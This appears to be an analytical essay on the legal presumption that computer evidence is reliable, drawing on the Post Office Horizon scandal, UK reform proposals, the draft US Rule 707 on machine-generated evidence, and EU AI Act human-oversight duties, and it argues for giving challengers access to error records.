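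Critics reply that the presumption made those failures possible. The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists argued in 2021 that, under the presumption, defendants need evidence of a fault to challenge the computer but need the owner's records to find that evidence. A judge who assumes that a system works can easily see a request for its error logs as a fishing expedition. The group proposed that anyone relying on a computer's output should disclose at the outset its known defects and how its owner manages them.

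The government is right that the failures to disclose breached existing duties, and honest disclosure would have let many defendants rebut the presumption. But the critics are also right that the presumption gave the Post Office an incentive to say nothing about Horizon's faults. A duty to prove that the system was reliable would have removed that incentive, because silence would have hurt the Post Office's case.

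Still, bringing back section 69 might not have helped much. Years after its repeal, Fujitsu employees were still signing statements for prosecutions that used almost its exact words, declaring that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault did not matter. If the court asks only for a declaration, a company that believes in its system, or wants others to believe in it, will supply one.

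An older case also counts against section 69. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture. Patricia Owen denied stealing £6,000 from the Post Office, but a court convicted her in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. Flinders reports that forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" Capture had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office blamed its users. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent Owen's case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025, 22 years after her death. A right to challenge the software is worth little once the records have gone, and James Arbuthnot, a peer who campaigns for sub-postmasters, points out that nobody could expect them to have kept their papers for more than 25 years.

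### Recorded and generated evidence

Between 21 January and 15 April 2025, the UK government sought evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it. A general return to section 69 could require proof about every phone that had sent a text message, so the government proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates. Its examples were accounting programs such as Horizon, automated detection of fraud or plagiarism, and reports compiled automatically from entries on handheld devices. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, including messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones.

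The distinction is useful because it separates the verdicts a machine reaches from the information it stores. A text message is a person's statement, and the phone only has to preserve it. Horizon's shortfall figures were the system's own conclusions about what a branch should hold. But the breathalyser is misclassified, since it calculates an alcohol level from a physical measurement. A better reason for excluding it is that the police may use only approved types of evidential breath-testing machine, and these check their own calibration during each test. This is already positive evidence of reliability, so there is little point in proving it again at every trial.

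Parts of a single report may need different treatment. Nicole Owens, a public defender in Idaho who took part in the American debate on machine evidence, says that a copy of a phone's contents may need no expert to explain it. But if an AI tool then uses those contents to infer who is connected with whom, she thinks the result needs a different analysis.

In the call for evidence, the government promised to summarise the responses but did not commit to any reform. In July 2026, the Home Office announced in *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* that the government would legislate to let police use AI to review and summarise the material in an investigation. This change concerns disclosure, not the presumption. Officers currently have to describe each file that could be relevant, and an average fraud case contains more than four million documents.

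This could improve disclosure, because no team can read four million documents carefully. But an AI verdict of "irrelevant" could also decide whether a defendant ever sees the document that would clear her. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* argues that in past disclosure failures, the document could often be found but nobody recognised what it meant. A system told to look for evidence that someone knew of a fraud may flag the word "scheme" and miss the ordinary-looking email that helps the defence.

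Random audits would help, but they can miss rare documents. Suppose a system marks 4.9 million documents as irrelevant, and lawyers read 3,000 of them at random without finding anything useful to the defence. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the documents are useful. Almost 4,900 useful documents could still remain, and the defence might need only one of them.

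### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal courts already test the reliability of human experts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert's opinion must show that it more likely than not helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. It is unclear whether the rule applies when a party presents a machine's conclusion without an expert.

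Courts may require little proof that a device is reliable. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes a mail-theft case in which a woman posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother as a test, and it arrived. She then posted one to herself and traced it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but an appeals court held in 2025 that her evidence met the low standard for showing that a process produces accurate results. One successful test is weak evidence of reliability, though the ruling is less troubling for a familiar tracking device than for an untested AI system.

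The committee's solution was Rule 707, which it published in draft for comment in August 2025. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702(a)-(d)", the four conditions for experts. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", and the accompanying note gives thermometers and electronic scales as examples. It therefore kept something like the old English presumption for simple devices but required positive evidence for complicated ones.

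Of the 59 written comments that the committee counted, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The objections pulled in different directions:

- *It covers too much.* The American Association for Justice, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, warned that it could make courts apply stricter standards to location data and surveillance footage that they now admit routinely.
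- *It is too lenient.* Lawyers for Civil Justice wanted a presumption that a machine's opinion is admissible only through an expert. Other critics feared that the rule would open a route for using AI evidence without one.
- *It costs too much.* Poorer litigants might be unable to pay for experts on complex systems.
- *It is unnecessary.* The American Bar Association called it redundant, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. The Justice Department said that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already deal with it, while federal public defenders said they were seeing such evidence now.

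The objection about cost is serious, but someone has to pay under either default. Without the rule, the person challenging the machine must pay for an expert, and that person usually knows less about the machine and may be a defendant with no money.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to seek more advice in the autumn instead of sending the rule forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the revised draft that the committee's members preferred. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

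Under the draft note, a court should usually find that a method has not been shown to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This is close to Durán and Formanek's view that a good enough record can make up for a process that nobody can follow. Because a system can be reliable in some conditions and not in others, the note directs courts to consider whether it was validated in circumstances similar enough to the case. Courts should also consider whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to the system.

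However, the revised definition of AI covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a program that adds up a branch's transactions arguably makes none of these. The American draft might therefore leave out a system like Horizon, the first example in the British proposal.

The same committee is considering a different default for deepfakes, which are recordings or other items fabricated with AI. Under draft Rule 901(c), a person who alleges a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fabricated. If they do, the other side must show that it is more likely than not genuine. This protects parties from having to defend every video against a bare accusation. But Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce that evidence if deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra,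 acknowledged the difficulty and suggested looking at other signs, such as which device an item came from.

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, to hear from technical experts and lawyers. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", and the committee appeared split. Rule 707 was still a draft when *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on November 3 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

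### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates human oversight before any dispute begins. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and some kinds of police work. A system that reviews ordinary software changes would not usually count as high-risk.

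Article 14 says that the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

These requirements do not specify whether an overseer should accept a verdict she has no reason to doubt. The article does set a default for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in policing and border control cases where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

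The requirement about automation bias is the hardest to turn into better decisions. Planted errors lowered the Pakistani doctors' scores despite the course they had taken. Overseers who know they may trust a machine too much still don't know which of its verdicts are wrong. The requirement about limits and faults is more promising, because it could oblige a company to tell overseers where its system tends to fail, which would give them reasons to doubt a verdict that they could not have found alone.

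Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, Article 14's human oversight duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, to uses such as recruitment and credit, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the duties may begin later than originally scheduled.

### Why access to evidence of failure matters

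If courts presume that a machine is right until someone shows a fault, the reliability of that presumption depends on how likely people are to find the faults that exist. Suppose a company disputes 1,000 shortfalls with its branch managers, and software errors caused 100 of them. If the managers can read the error logs, they might expose 80 of those errors. Of the remaining 920 shortfalls, 20 would be false, or about 2%. If the managers can't read the logs, they might expose only five errors, and 95 of the remaining 995 shortfalls would be false. That is 9.5%, almost the same as the 10% before anyone looked. In the second case, a judge can infer little about the software from the managers' failure to show a fault, because they lacked the information to find one.

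The Horizon records also meant little until they were put together. Each sub-postmaster saw only her own branch's shortfalls, just as the doctors saw only their own patients' sepsis alerts, and she could suspect that the mistake was hers. The pattern became clear when hundreds of people sued together and obtained documents about the whole system. For the same reason, an overseer's duty to look for defeaters achieves little if the company that sells her AI system keeps all the failure reports to itself.

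As with Horizon, the people affected by a learned model's verdicts usually can't inspect it, and the company that runs it may have a commercial reason to call it reliable. When an accounting program like Horizon miscalculates, an engineer can often trace the error to particular lines of code, log it and repair it. A learned model, however, may give a wrong verdict even when every part of it is working as its developers intended, so it could pass section 69's test of "operating properly" and still be unreliable on the question before the court.

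In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a case in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a wrong facial recognition match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. If the real offender was not in it, the software could have worked as designed by returning the closest face, even though that face belonged to the wrong person.

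A model's answers may also be impossible to reproduce. In a New York case about a trust, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculation of damages but could not remember what he had typed. The court tried Copilot for itself and got a different value each time it repeated a prompt.

In one respect, a learned model is easier to challenge than Horizon was. Someone with access to the model can run it on thousands of invented cases to see how often it goes wrong, or repeat the disputed case with small changes. Sub-postmasters could not test Horizon this way. But the challenger needs the same version of the model and the exact input it received, and companies replace their models often.

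If the software company puts the burden of proof on developers who contest an "unsafe" verdict, it has to give them a fair chance to meet that burden. It should keep the input, model version and output for every verdict, and a log of known errors that developers can search without first proving that an error exists. If it can't produce those records when a developer asks, it should stop presuming the verdict is right and have someone read the code.
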